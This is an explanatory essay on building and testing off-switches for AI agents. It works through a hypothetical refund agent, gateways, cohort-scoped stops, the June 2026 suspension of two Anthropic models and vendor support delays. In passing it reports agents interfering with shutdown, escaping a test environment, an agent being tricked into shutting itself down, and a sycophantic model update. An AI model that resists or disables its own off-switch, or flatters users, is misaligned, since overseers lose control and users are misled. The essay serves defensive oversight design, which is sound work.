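Suppose the retailer's staff order the stop at 14:05. The refund agent has given five disputed cases to a sub-agent, which runs as a separate program with its own token, valid until 14:14. Sixty customer messages are in the queue. Six refunds are already with the payment company, as is usual when the agent pays two a second and each takes three seconds. A scheduled job that resubmits failed refunds will run at 14:10.

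If the staff shut down only the main agent's process, the platform restarts it, the agent works through the queue, and the overpayments resume. The sub-agent keeps running throughout. On average, one of the sub-agent's five cases and 12 of the 60 waiting messages end in overpayments, for a total of $650. Losses then continue at $1,200 a minute as new messages arrive.

In the coordinated shutdown, the orchestrator takes no more messages and hands nothing further to the sub-agent, and the issuer gives neither of them a new token. Customers can still write in, and their messages wait. At the same time the gateway begins to refuse refund calls from both agents, and the payment company cancels the key. The six refunds that it has already accepted go through, at an average cost of $60. The sub-agent's token is still valid, but the gateway refuses its calls anyway. These two steps should follow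 from a single command, because they end the losses. The later steps make sure that the losses don't come back. (Cutting access this abruptly can leave transactions half-finished, and the retailer has to sort those out before a restart.)

The orchestrator then cancels the main agent's run and passes the cancellation on to the sub-agent, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends whenever someone interrupts a parent agent. The reply is weak evidence that the work has stopped, because Zhu and Wang note that under both MCP and A2A, the common protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, cancelling a task is a request that the other side attempts to carry out. So the staff also disable any task that would start when the agent's signal disappears, and then end both programs. They move the 60 messages to a holding list, since the customers still need an answer, and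 cancel the automatic retries of refunds that the gateway refused.

Next they turn off the 14:10 job and set the platform to keep no copies of the agent running. The platform may have restarted a copy before then, but that copy can't make payments because its access has already been revoked. This is another reason to revoke access early.

A person or program separate from the agent should do the final check. Lu advises running it after an urgent shutdown, so that it doesn't delay the stop. The checker looks for running processes, pending tasks and active schedules, and tries the old credentials at every gateway. It then compares the payment company's record with the retailer's own. Any refund accepted after 14:05, other than the six, means that something is still issuing refunds.

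Work in transit is a subtler problem. Suppose the orchestrator's log shows that it sent the sub-agent five cases, but the sub-agent's log shows only four. Both programs look idle, and both logs may be accurate, because the fifth case could still be on its way. Zhu and Wang propose numbering every handover and matching each one sent with a record that it was accepted, was rejected or expired. Computer scientists have long used similar counting methods to tell whether a distributed computation has finished. A stop requires more than idleness, however, because a timer or a valid key can restart an idle system.

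Until someone finds the fifth case, nobody knows whether the agent has stopped. Zhu and Wang treat this uncertainty as a separate verdict, alongside "stopped" and "not stopped", and never change it to "stopped" just because time has run out. While the gateway is closed, the missing case can't lead to a refund, so the retailer can tolerate not knowing for a while. It shouldn't reopen the gateway until it has found the case.

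### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

Every step above relies on controls that the agent itself doesn't operate. Four premises support that arrangement:

1. *A deployer most needs a stop when the agent is malfunctioning.* It may be following faulty instructions or misreading its data, or somebody may have manipulated it.
2. *Nobody can rely on a malfunctioning agent to carry out an order to stop.* Perez describes agents that drift over a line through a series of small, sensible-looking steps, without any single act that signals danger. He also reports the opposite failure. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An agent that accepts stop orders on its own judgement may ignore the right person and obey the wrong one.
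3. *An agent that can alter the switch may disable it without any intention to resist.* Suppose the refund agent has the task of keeping refunds flowing and permission to change system settings. A gateway that refuses every payment looks like a fault, and the agent may repair it. The Stanford post makes the same point about any agent that treats shutdown as one more obstacle to its goal, and tests have found that models do sometimes interfere with shutdown.
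4. *The agent doesn't need access to the switch to do its job.* To pay a refund it has to be able to request a payment. It doesn't have to edit the gateway's rules or read the key store.

The stop should therefore work without the agent's cooperation, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The agent should also have no permission to change the records of what it started, since a shutdown that relies on a falsified list will miss some of what the agent started.

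The last premise is the weakest. It holds for an agent that handles refunds, but a company may use another agent to manage its cloud settings, including access keys and network rules, and that agent needs permission to change them. The deployer can instead withhold permission to change only the few settings that control the agent's own off-switch, but this takes more work and is easier to get wrong.

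Whether an agent can interfere with a stop depends more on the agent's permissions than on where the stop runs. An operating-system rule on the agent's own machine is safer than a gateway on another continent if the agent has the password to the gateway but can't change the rule. Khan prefers a gateway outside the agent framework because the framework's own controls failed in his tests, even with no model involved. But he accepts that a framework could contain a sound checkpoint, and describes the choice as one of engineering and trust.

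A deployer also cannot be certain that the switch is out of an agent's reach. The OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped a test environment, and IT Brew asks whether such agents might also turn off a kill switch. They might if the gateway has a flaw they can exploit. This is a reason to keep the gateway small, and to revoke the key as well so that an agent would have to defeat two separate controls.

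### What a gateway costs

A gateway need not slow calls much. When Khan ran SoundGate on simulated customer-service tasks, it added about a millisecond to each write (a call that changes something), which no customer would notice on a refund that takes three seconds. Calls that only read data need not pass through the gateway. Khan also measured about 12,000 approvals a second on one machine, with every decision saved to disk, and the refund agent needs only two a second. These are one researcher's measurements of his own software, but even if they were a hundred times too favourable, the gateway would still be fast enough for the retailer.

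The more serious objection is that a gateway is a single point of failure. Khan made SoundGate fail-closed, so a tool that can't reach it must not act. He tested this by killing the gateway mid-session. The next action failed, as intended, and after a restart the gateway still blocked a repeat of an action it had approved before the crash. Failing closed suits refunds, but it could be the wrong choice for an agent that dispatches ambulances.

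Running several gateways reduces the risk of an outage but makes a complete stop harder, because the stop order has to reach every one. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows what happens when it reaches only some of them. If the retailer had eight gateways with traffic spread evenly, and four missed the order, the overpayments would continue at $600 a minute. The retailer can limit this by giving each gateway a short lease, so that any gateway that loses contact closes by itself. It could also run only two gateways, which is enough for two refunds a second.

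A gateway that holds the payment key also attracts attackers, since anyone who takes it over can pay themselves or stop refunds. But without a gateway, several of the retailer's programs would hold the key, and each would be a target too.

### Switches built into chips

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting the off-switch in the hardware by building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip. Each block performs a minor but essential function, such as routing data in one of two directions, only while its usage allowance is above zero. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation. The block generates a new random number for each licence, and an authorising body returns a signed approval for that number, so old licences cannot be reused.

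Petrie's design halts a chip by withholding licences because an "off" signal may not reach a stolen chip in an unknown, shielded building. Someone trying to use the chip without a licence would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The design exists only on paper, and he leaves open who should decide on the licences, mentioning regulators and the parties to an international agreement as candidates.

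Such a switch works even against whoever physically holds the chip, which none of the software switches can do. But a chip in a data centre may serve many customers at once, and halting it halts all of their work, including work unrelated to refunds. The switch is also slow by design, because Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a broken network connection doesn't shut down legitimate users. Halting the chip would also leave the retailer's queue, sub-agent and payment key as they were, because those are on ordinary computers.

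Hardware could also be used more narrowly, to stop a single agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Nvidia's September 2026 announcement of a platform that confines each agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment. Separate hardware can quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Nvidia's description is the only evidence for this so far. If the platform works as described, an agent that had taken over its own machine could not reach the switch, and the switch could halt that agent without shutting down the chips that everyone else is using.

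## Stopping one cohort instead of the whole system

The coordinated shutdown stops 24 overpayments a minute, but it also holds up 96 correct refunds a minute. To hold up fewer correct refunds, the retailer could stop a single cohort, which is a set of requests, users, versions or sessions that share a recorded attribute and that the deployer can stop together. Refunds in the affected currency form a cohort if the payment software has a record of each refund's currency before it pays. Wrong refunds don't form a cohort, because no record marks a refund as wrong until somebody has checked it. The staff therefore have to find a recorded attribute that most of the wrong refunds share and few of the correct ones do.

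### From one request to the whole system

The scope of a stop is how much of the system it halts. These are the most useful scopes, roughly from narrow to wide:

| Scope | What the switch selects on | What the stop halts for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The request's number | One refund |
| Session | The conversation's number | Any further action in one conversation |
| Agent | The agent's identity | The sub-agent for disputed cases, while the main agent keeps working |
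| Tool | The tool's name | All payments, while the agent still looks up orders and writes emails |
| Flow | The kind of work | All refund work, while AI work for the delivery desk continues |
| Customer account | The account number | Everything the system does for one customer |
| Region | The country of the order | Everything the system does for customers in one country |
| Model version | The version's label | Every task that the updated version handles, in any country |
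| Whole system | Nothing | Everything |

The order is only rough, because the scopes overlap. A customer account covers a handful of requests at a shop, but at a company that sells software to other companies, it may cover a firm with thousands of users. Staff can also combine attributes to narrow the scope. If only the updated version overpays refunds in the affected currency, they can stop that version's refunds in that currency rather than all refunds in it.

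How much to stop also depends on what has gone wrong. If the problem is a malicious user of a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking that user's network address or restricting their access to the model, which does not affect other users.

### What the switch has to know

A narrow stop works only if every action carries the relevant attribute at the moment it happens and the switch can select on that attribute. If the retailer's accounts list the currency of each refund but update overnight, they can't be used to stop refunds in one currency at 14:05. The gateway does the blocking, so the orchestrator must send it the currency along with the amount and account number.

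Financial law already includes this precondition. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately ("kill functionality"). The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, because otherwise it couldn't cancel one trader's orders without cancelling everyone's. Knight Capital had this problem in 2012, when its staff couldn't quickly tell which system was behind the trades.

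A feature flag can stop a cohort if the program passes the relevant attributes, called the evaluation context, each time it checks the flag. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events*, part of a common standard for monitoring data, lists email domain, membership tier and country as examples of user attributes a rule can select on. The refund program would pass the currency, and a rule would return "off" for one currency and "on" for the rest. According to Datadog's flag documentation, *Evaluation Context*, a flag without this context can still switch a feature on or off, but it can't match rules that filter on attributes. If the program doesn't send the currency, the retailer can therefore use the flag only to stop all refunds.

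Fewer controls are also available for a narrow stop. If the retailer uses a single key to pay refunds in every currency, revoking it stops all 120 refunds a minute, so only the gateway can stop refunds in one currency. The retailer could ask the payment company for a separate key for each currency, if it offers them.

### What one product can select

MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. The company says an operator can use it to stop a single request, a session, one instance of an agent or, in an emergency, an entire tenant, which Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes as a whole company account. MuleSoft contrasts this with platforms where the only option is to shut down the agent's whole environment, including the healthy agents in it.

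MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* gives instructions only for the agent scope. The switch reads an agent's identity from a signed token and blocks that agent at the model proxies, which are checkpoints between agents and the models they call. MuleSoft's announcement promises a simultaneous block at every proxy, but the documentation says the block works only at proxies where the operator has installed the kill-switch policy, so a forgotten proxy would let the agent through.

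None of the four advertised scopes fits the refund fault. One agent pays refunds in every currency, so stopping it would halt all 120 refunds a minute, while stopping single requests or sessions would mean stopping 24 new ones every minute. The retailer could instead run a separate agent, with its own identity, for each currency, but it would still need its own payment gateway. Axios reports that the product blocks any credentials the agent needs, but the documentation describes only cutting off access to models, which wouldn't stop refunds the model has already requested.

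### Staged releases and cells

A retailer can also set up cohorts in advance, so that a fault in an update affects only a small one at first. In a staged release, the retailer applies the update to a small share of requests, say 5%, and extends it in steps if nothing goes wrong. Flag software can choose the 5% by a pseudorandom calculation on an identifier such as the customer number, so that each customer stays on the same version from one message to the next. OpenFeature, an open standard for feature flags, calls this fractional evaluation.

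At 5%, the updated version pays six refunds a minute, of which 1.2 are wrong on average, and the retailer loses $60 a minute instead of $1,200. Staff can stop those six without interrupting the other 114. If the stop takes 454 seconds, as in the earlier example, the total loss falls from $9,080 to $454.

This assumes that somebody notices the fault just as quickly, which is doubtful. Detection took four minutes in that example, during which 96 wrong refunds went out. If the monitoring program raises an alarm only after 96 wrong refunds, detection now takes 80 minutes, and the loss before detection is still $4,800. The later delays cost another $214, so the total is $5,014. To get the full benefit, the retailer has to watch the new version more closely than the old one. The new version issues six refunds a minute, few enough to check every one. The European trading rules require a firm to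 set limits on the value and number of an algorithm's orders, among other things, before deploying it, and the regulation's preamble adds that the firm should monitor the algorithm's activity more intensively.

Cells separate users more thoroughly. A cell is an independent copy of the system that serves its own share of the users and shares no data with the other copies. A router sends each request to the right cell using a partition key, an attribute that every request must carry, such as a customer number. The Amazon Web Services guidance *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* describes a system with ten cells, where a failure in one leaves 90% of requests unaffected.

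With cells, even a crude stop has a narrow effect. If each cell has its own machines, queue and payment key, the retailer can revoke one cell's key or shut down its machines while the other nine cells keep running. The stop doesn't depend on a rule that must correctly identify the currency of each refund.

The partition key determines which faults a cell can contain. Suppose the retailer divides customers among ten cells by customer number, so that each cell pays 12 refunds a minute, 2.4 of them in the affected currency. If only one cell has received the faulty update, shutting it down ends all the overpayments and delays just 9.6 correct refunds a minute. If all ten have received it, every cell overpays and the division does not contain the fault, which is why AWS counts updating every cell at once as a mistake. Dividing the cells by currency would contain the fault even if every cell had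 the update. But those cells could be very unequal in size, and AWS recommends a tested maximum size for every cell.

All cells share the router, so a fault in it can reach every cell. AWS therefore advises keeping it as simple as possible. Having an AI model read each message and choose the cell would be unwise.

### How wide to stop

Once the staff have stopped the affected currency, they have to decide about the other 96 refunds a minute, which the fault may also have reached. Suppose that handling a delayed refund costs the retailer $2 and an overpayment costs $50. Let *p* be the chance that the fault has spread to the rest and makes every refund there $50 too high. For each minute:

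- Stopping the rest costs 96 × $2 = $192.
- Leaving the rest running costs 96 × $50 × *p* = $4,800 × *p* on average.

The two costs are equal when *p* is 192 ÷ 4,800, or 4%. If *p* is higher, widening the stop is the cheaper choice. The number of refunds cancels out, so the threshold is the cost of a delay divided by the cost of an error.

The threshold rises to 20% if a delay costs $10 because customers phone to complain, or if a delay still costs $2 but the fault would affect only one in five of the remaining refunds. Widening the stop is never worthwhile if a delay does more harm than an error, as it might for an agent that passes on urgent messages to doctors.

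For the retailer, 4% is a low bar. When the staff have just learned that one currency is wrong, they can hardly be 96% sure that the others are right. They should therefore stop all refunds first and narrow the stop as they learn more. Suppose it takes them ten minutes to find out how far the fault extends. The cost over those ten minutes is:

| First stop | If the fault is in one currency | If the fault is in all currencies |
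|---|---|---|
| All refunds | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| The affected currency only | $480 | $48,480 |

Starting with the widest stop wastes $1,920 if the fault is confined to one currency and saves $46,080 if it isn't. Feldgoise and colleagues advise whoever orders a stop to look for the least disruptive intervention that will halt the incident. This advice works when staff know the source of the incident. In the first minutes they usually don't, so the widest stop may be the least disruptive one they can rely on.

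Narrowing the stop to the affected cohort can be quick. In the affected currency, every refund since the update is $50 too high. If the fault works the same way in other currencies, one correct refund since the update is enough to show that a currency is unaffected.

An intermittent fault takes more checking. Suppose the staff think there is a 50% chance that the fault has spread and that, if it has, it makes one in five refunds wrong at random. If they check seven of the other refunds at random and all are correct, the chance that the fault has spread falls to about 17%. The expected share of wrong refunds is then a fifth of that, about 3.5%, so the staff can let the rest resume. After only six correct refunds, the expected share would be slightly above 4%.

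Starting wide makes sense only if the staff can narrow the stop soon. Holding the 96 correct refunds a minute for a whole day would cost $276,480 at $2 per delayed refund, and the cost of each delay would probably rise over that time. If the stop itself does serious harm, or nobody expects a quick diagnosis, it can be better to start narrow and widen the stop if the fault turns up elsewhere.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

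The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 targeted a cohort that the company couldn't identify. Anthropic had released both models on 9 June as versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems against attack.

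Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told government officials on the Thursday night that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At 1 p.m. Eastern on Friday 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. They were still available when a written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

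Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order, legally an export control, also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person access.

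Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had disabled both models for every customer because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It also asked AWS, which offered the models to its own customers, to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of AWS's notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

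Anthropic could limit the stop by model, so it kept all its other models running. It couldn't limit the stop by nationality because it had no reliable record of its users' nationalities. A user's location doesn't reveal nationality, and one business account may serve employees and customers from many countries. Recording nationality also requires a definition. The export rule, as quoted in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, uses a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

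Anthropic could perhaps have asked customers to declare their users' nationality, but declarations take time to collect and can be false. With an order already in force, each mistake might have broken the law. By the refund calculation, an error was serious enough that even a small chance of one justified the widest stop. That stop was also very disruptive, since by Anthropic's account Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people.

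Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether any stop was necessary. Anthropic said other public models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously.

Access returned in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that a 26 June letter from the Commerce Secretary lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the exemption covered foreign staff, Anthropic only had to check whether a user belonged to a listed organisation, which it could do, and not the user's nationality, which it couldn't. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

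The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was due to return on the large cloud platforms later. Perez observes that current legal provisions on stopping AI almost entirely leave out this kind of staged return.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The classifier stops individual requests from users of any nationality, whereas the government had tried to stop a group of users. This targets the actual problem much more closely, but Anthropic took over two weeks to get the classifier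 ready, and a narrow stop can help in the first hour only if it already exists.

### Where cohorts break down

**Shared memory.** Many agents save notes that they consult in later tasks. Suppose the refund agent, while working in the affected currency, saves the false rule that the retailer refunds postage on every order. The staff stop refunds in that currency, but the agent reads the note while handling other refunds and overpays those customers too. Cells prevent this if they share no data. Without cells, the retailer can label each note with the currency and model version that produced it, so that stopping a cohort also hides the notes it wrote. If the notes have no labels, the chance that the fault has spread is probably well above 4%, and the staff should stop all refunds.

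Many companies build models into internal tools that all their staff use. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such companies might need controls on these tools and agents, because foreign employees could reach a restricted model through them. If an internal agent calls the model under its own identity, the model's vendor can't tell which employee is behind a request. Blocking the agent then cuts off everyone, while leaving it running gives barred employees access to the model. MuleSoft's product has a similar limit because its kill switch selects by agent, and it records the person an agent is acting for only for attribution. Stopping only the barred users requires each call to identify both the person and the agent, and the gateway to be able to select on both.

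A stop can miss its target if an attribute is recorded wrongly. MuleSoft's switch compares agent identifiers character by character, so one typo in the list of blocked agents leaves an agent running. Attributes can also have misleading names. OpenFeature's *Evaluation Context* gives the computer's region as an example of an attribute that a program can set once for all its requests. If the retailer's staff use "region" to stop refunds to one country, they may instead stop whatever the servers in that country are handling, including refunds to customers elsewhere.

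Blank fields are probably more common. Suppose that 5% of refunds, or six a minute, reach the gateway with no currency recorded. A rule that blocks the affected currency lets them all through, including 1.2 overpayments a minute, which cost $60 a minute. The staff could instead have the gateway pay only refunds in currencies they have cleared. The blank refunds would then wait, at a cost of $12 a minute. The gateway should also take the currency from the order record and not from the agent, since a faulty agent may get it wrong.

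Stopping one cohort treats people unequally. A stop for one currency mostly delays refunds to people in one country. The retailer can justify this for an hour, because the fault is in that currency, but it gets harder to justify after a week. The order to Anthropic is harder to defend, because it excluded people by nationality over a weakness in safeguards that were the same for every user. According to Mayer Brown, a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, is unprecedented, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The list that followed created another inequality by readmitting more than 100 companies and institutions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which ones the government would choose.

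Withdrawing both models from everyone avoided this problem, but it also cut off the Americans whom the order did not cover. The retailer can do better by keeping the stop narrow and having staff pay the stopped refunds by hand. Customers in the affected currency still get their money, and if the $2 for a delayed refund covers the manual work, this costs $48 a minute.

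## Stopping without the vendor and without a ticket

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers lost a model they still wanted to use. A deployer may instead urgently need to stop an AI system when the vendor can't or won't help. It then needs a vendor-independent stop, which it can carry out without any action by the vendor or any service the vendor runs.

To test a stop, imagine the vendor in three conditions and ask whether the stop would still work in each:

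- The vendor is unreachable, for example because an outage has taken down its website and support desk.
- The vendor is unwilling. This doesn't require bad faith, since it may doubt that the caller has the right to shut down the retailer's system, or it may see nothing wrong.
- The vendor is itself the source of the fault, perhaps through a model update that it still believes is an improvement.

Suppose the retailer's staff want to cut the refund agent off from its model. They could log in to the vendor's website and delete the key the orchestrator uses to call the model, but this fails the test because the website may be down. Deleting the orchestrator's own copy of the key passes, as does blocking the vendor's address on the retailer's network. Closing the gateway and cancelling the payment key also pass if the vendor runs neither. A stop can pass this test and still be slow or incomplete.

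### Staff, control panels and credentials

A deployer depends on the vendor's staff if someone at the vendor has to act before the system stops. This is the easiest dependency to notice, because the deployer has to ask the vendor for the stop.

A dependency on the vendor's control panel is easier to overlook, because the deployer's own staff can press the button without anyone's permission. But the button is on a web page that the vendor runs, behind the vendor's login, and the command travels over the vendor's systems.

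Third, stopping the agent depends on who controls its credentials. Suppose the retailer buys a finished refund agent, and the vendor keeps the payment key on its own servers. If the retailer opened the account with the payment company, it can cancel the key there without asking the vendor. If the vendor opened the account and bills the retailer afterwards, only the vendor can cancel the key.

A deployer may also need a credential from another company to stop its AI system. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage in Virginia. For about an hour and a half, the service that issues temporary credentials returned errors, and many customers couldn't sign in to the control panel. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, so an agent on one of them could have kept working while its owner's staff couldn't log in to shut it down. In this example,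 AWS would be the retailer's cloud host, but a company that also buys its models through AWS would depend on it for both hosting and models.

Buying the switch from a third company replaces one dependency with another. ServiceNow, a business-software company, sells a product that it says can pause, redirect or stop any agent in an enterprise, including agents built on other vendors' models. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Your company’s AI could delete everything in 9 seconds*, describes an on-stage demonstration in which an agent received instructions in a simulated attack to set shipping prices to $1 and not to log the change. Pressing one button revoked the agent's permissions. The switch could still work when the model's vendor is down, but the deployer would rely on ServiceNow's service and login, and a staged demonstration is weak evidence of how they would perform in an emergency.

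### The case against tickets

A ticket is a written request that waits in a queue until somebody deals with it. A deployer that can stop its agent only through a ticket can't count on stopping it in time. The agent can do harm as fast as its software runs, while the ticket passes through a series of people and queues, each adding delay. Whoever finally reads it works for another company, doesn't know the deployer's system and has other customers. The failure may also be at the vendor, which could keep it from responding to the ticket at all.

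The claim about speed is true of the refund agent but not of every agent. For an agent that only drafts internal reports, a ticket the vendor answers the next morning is good enough.

The published support procedures fit the claim about queues well. According to Anthropic's *How to get support*, a customer logs in, opens a messenger, chats with an AI support bot, picks an issue from a list and supplies details. If the problem needs more investigation, the bot passes it to a team that replies in writing. There is no telephone support. On some business accounts, only owners and administrators can reach a person, so the employee on duty at night may get no further than the bot. The *Enterprise Support Policy* of OpenHands, which makes AI agents for programming, applies response targets only to tickets filed in its portal, not to e-mails.

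Tickets can also go to the wrong queue. In *Zero Data Retention (ZDR) request*, a log on OpenAI's forum, Shane describes a data storage request that began with a sales form. Support sent it back to the same form, and an escalation manager then confirmed that the form was the only route. The process took a week. This is one customer's unverified account, and an emergency report might well have moved faster.

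Software could open a ticket and other software could act on it immediately, which would remove the queues. But the ticket would then work as a switch on the vendor's control panel, and would fail whenever the panel failed.

Vendors acknowledge that they lack context about their customers' systems, though a customer can narrow this gap by preparing in advance and paying for support. AWS says that its fastest support team's ability to resolve a problem depends on the information available. If the customer hasn't registered a system in advance, the team starts with the health of AWS's own services and whatever the customer tells it. Google Cloud offers to learn a customer's architecture beforehand, but only with a support plan that costs at least $15,000 a month.

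The refund fault would also look unimportant to the vendor. Richpanel, which sells customer-service software, assigns a ticket's severity itself, according to its *Support hours and service levels*. It considers the health of its platform, the customer's message and whether the problem affects several accounts. During the refund fault, the platform is healthy and only one account is affected, so only the message can convey the urgency. Microsoft lets the customer choose the severity but may lower it if the customer doesn't work on the problem with Microsoft around the clock.

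The refund fault may well come from the retailer's own update, in which case the vendor's support desk is probably working normally. But support can fail on its own. OpenAI's *Some customers cannot message support* (2024) records a morning when some customers had trouble contacting support for over two hours while the models worked as usual. An affected customer with a runaway agent would have had trouble reaching the vendor while the agent still had a working model.

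In the October 2025 outage, AWS customers couldn't open, view or update support cases online for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region as planned. It was also designed to bypass an internal account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Such incidents are too few to show how often support fails, but they show that it can fail in an emergency even when a large company has planned for one.

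### What a promised response is worth

Many companies buy access to models through the large cloud providers, whose support plans include target times for the first response to a critical problem. The last column shows how much the refund agent would overpay if that response took the full target time.

| Support plan | First response to a critical problem | Overpayments by then |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Unified Operations | Under 5 minutes | $6,000 |
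| Google Cloud, Mission Critical add-on | 5 minutes | $6,000 |
| AWS, Enterprise | Under 15 minutes | $18,000 |
| Google Cloud, Premium | 15 minutes | $18,000 |
| Microsoft, Azure Rapid Response | Under 15 minutes | $18,000 |
| AWS, Business Support+ | Under 30 minutes | $36,000 |
| Microsoft, Azure Standard | Under 1 hour | $72,000 |
| OpenHands, Premium | 1 hour | $72,000 |
| OpenHands, Standard | 16 hours, weekdays only | $1,152,000 |

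According to Anthropic's support page, which gives no figures, response times vary with the plan and the severity of the problem, and some Enterprise customers have "prioritized options".

Even a five-minute response is 12 times as long as the retailer's 25-second limit. The fastest plans are also expensive. AWS charges at least $50,000 a month for Unified Operations, compared with $5,000 for Enterprise and $29 for Business Support+.

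These figures are for an initial response and don't commit the vendor to stopping anything. Microsoft defines the initial response time as ending when an engineer contacts the customer and starts working on the request. The engineer still has to understand the problem, find out whether Microsoft can stop the agent, and, if so, stop it. AWS promises only "every reasonable effort" to respond within 15 or 30 minutes on its two cheaper plans.

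Some AI companies also close their support desks at weekends. AssemblyAI, a speech-recognition company, provides technical support from Sunday evening to Friday evening, Pacific time, except on federal holidays (*What are your support hours and response time SLAs?*, 2025). Customers can send messages at any hour, but if a fault starts just after closing time on Friday, they have to wait 48 hours for support to reopen.

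Compensation is small too. Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises customers on software contracts, notes that Microsoft's uptime guarantee for OpenAI models on Azure measures only whether the endpoint answered. Microsoft credits 10% of the month's charge if the endpoint answers less than 99.9% of the time, and 25% if it answers less than 99% of the time. A retailer that pays $20,000 a month for its model could get back at most $5,000, about four minutes of overpayments. Microsoft would owe nothing under this guarantee if the model answered every request promptly but got the amounts wrong.

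### When the vendor's own update is the fault

In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks several changes to the training combined to cause this, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

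OpenAI released the update to users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. It monitored the model for two days and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday.

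The faulty version was therefore in use for about four days after its full release. During the last of those days, OpenAI was reachable and had already decided to roll it back, so a customer's ticket could hardly have sped up the process. If a vendor's update had caused the refund fault, waiting one day for a rollback would have cost the retailer $1.73 million.

OpenAI was replacing one version with another while the service kept running and had reason to go slowly, so this doesn't mean it needs a day to stop a model in an emergency. But a vendor's remedy is likely to be a similar replacement, because a vendor with many customers will usually want to keep its model available. The retailer wants the refunds to stop immediately and can tolerate an interruption.

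OpenAI also admits that it didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A company that noticed odd answers might have spent the weekend searching its own instructions for the cause. But if the company's own software stood between the model and its customers, it could have blocked the answers without finding the cause.

### A control panel that nobody can log in to

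Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. Its customers control their settings on a web page called the dashboard. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) explains how a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file exceeded a built-in limit, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed around the world. The failures began between 11:20 and 11:30 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

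The dashboard mostly worked, but most customers without an open session couldn't log in. The login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed with the rest of the network. Customers had trouble from 11:30 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30. By the second period the network had recovered, but a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard.

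For many customers, the crash had left little to switch off. Others had a problem more like the refund fault. Cloudflare's bot detection uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be human. On an older version of the network's software, nothing crashed, but every visitor scored zero, so customers' bot-blocking rules also blocked real people. Those customers needed to turn off the rules, but many would have been unable to log in to do it. Prince doesn't report how many were in this position.

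The outage also affected Cloudflare Access, which companies use to log employees in to internal tools. Most new logins failed until 13:05, although people who were already logged in could continue. If the retailer had put its off-switch behind Access, its staff could have been locked out of the switch even though it ran on their own machines.

A dashboard failure is most dangerous when the service behind it keeps running. This happened at Cloudflare in September 2025, when the dashboard and related APIs were wholly or partly unavailable for an hour while the network kept delivering stored files. In Cloudflare's analysis, Lianza traces the failure to an overload caused by a loop in the dashboard's own code. IsDown's *issues with Cloudflare Dashboard* (2026) records a similar failure of about three hours on 11 March 2026, and Pingoru's *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues*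 (2026) records one of 59 minutes on 12 June. If the refund agent's only off-switch were on a dashboard that failed for three hours, the retailer could lose $216,000.

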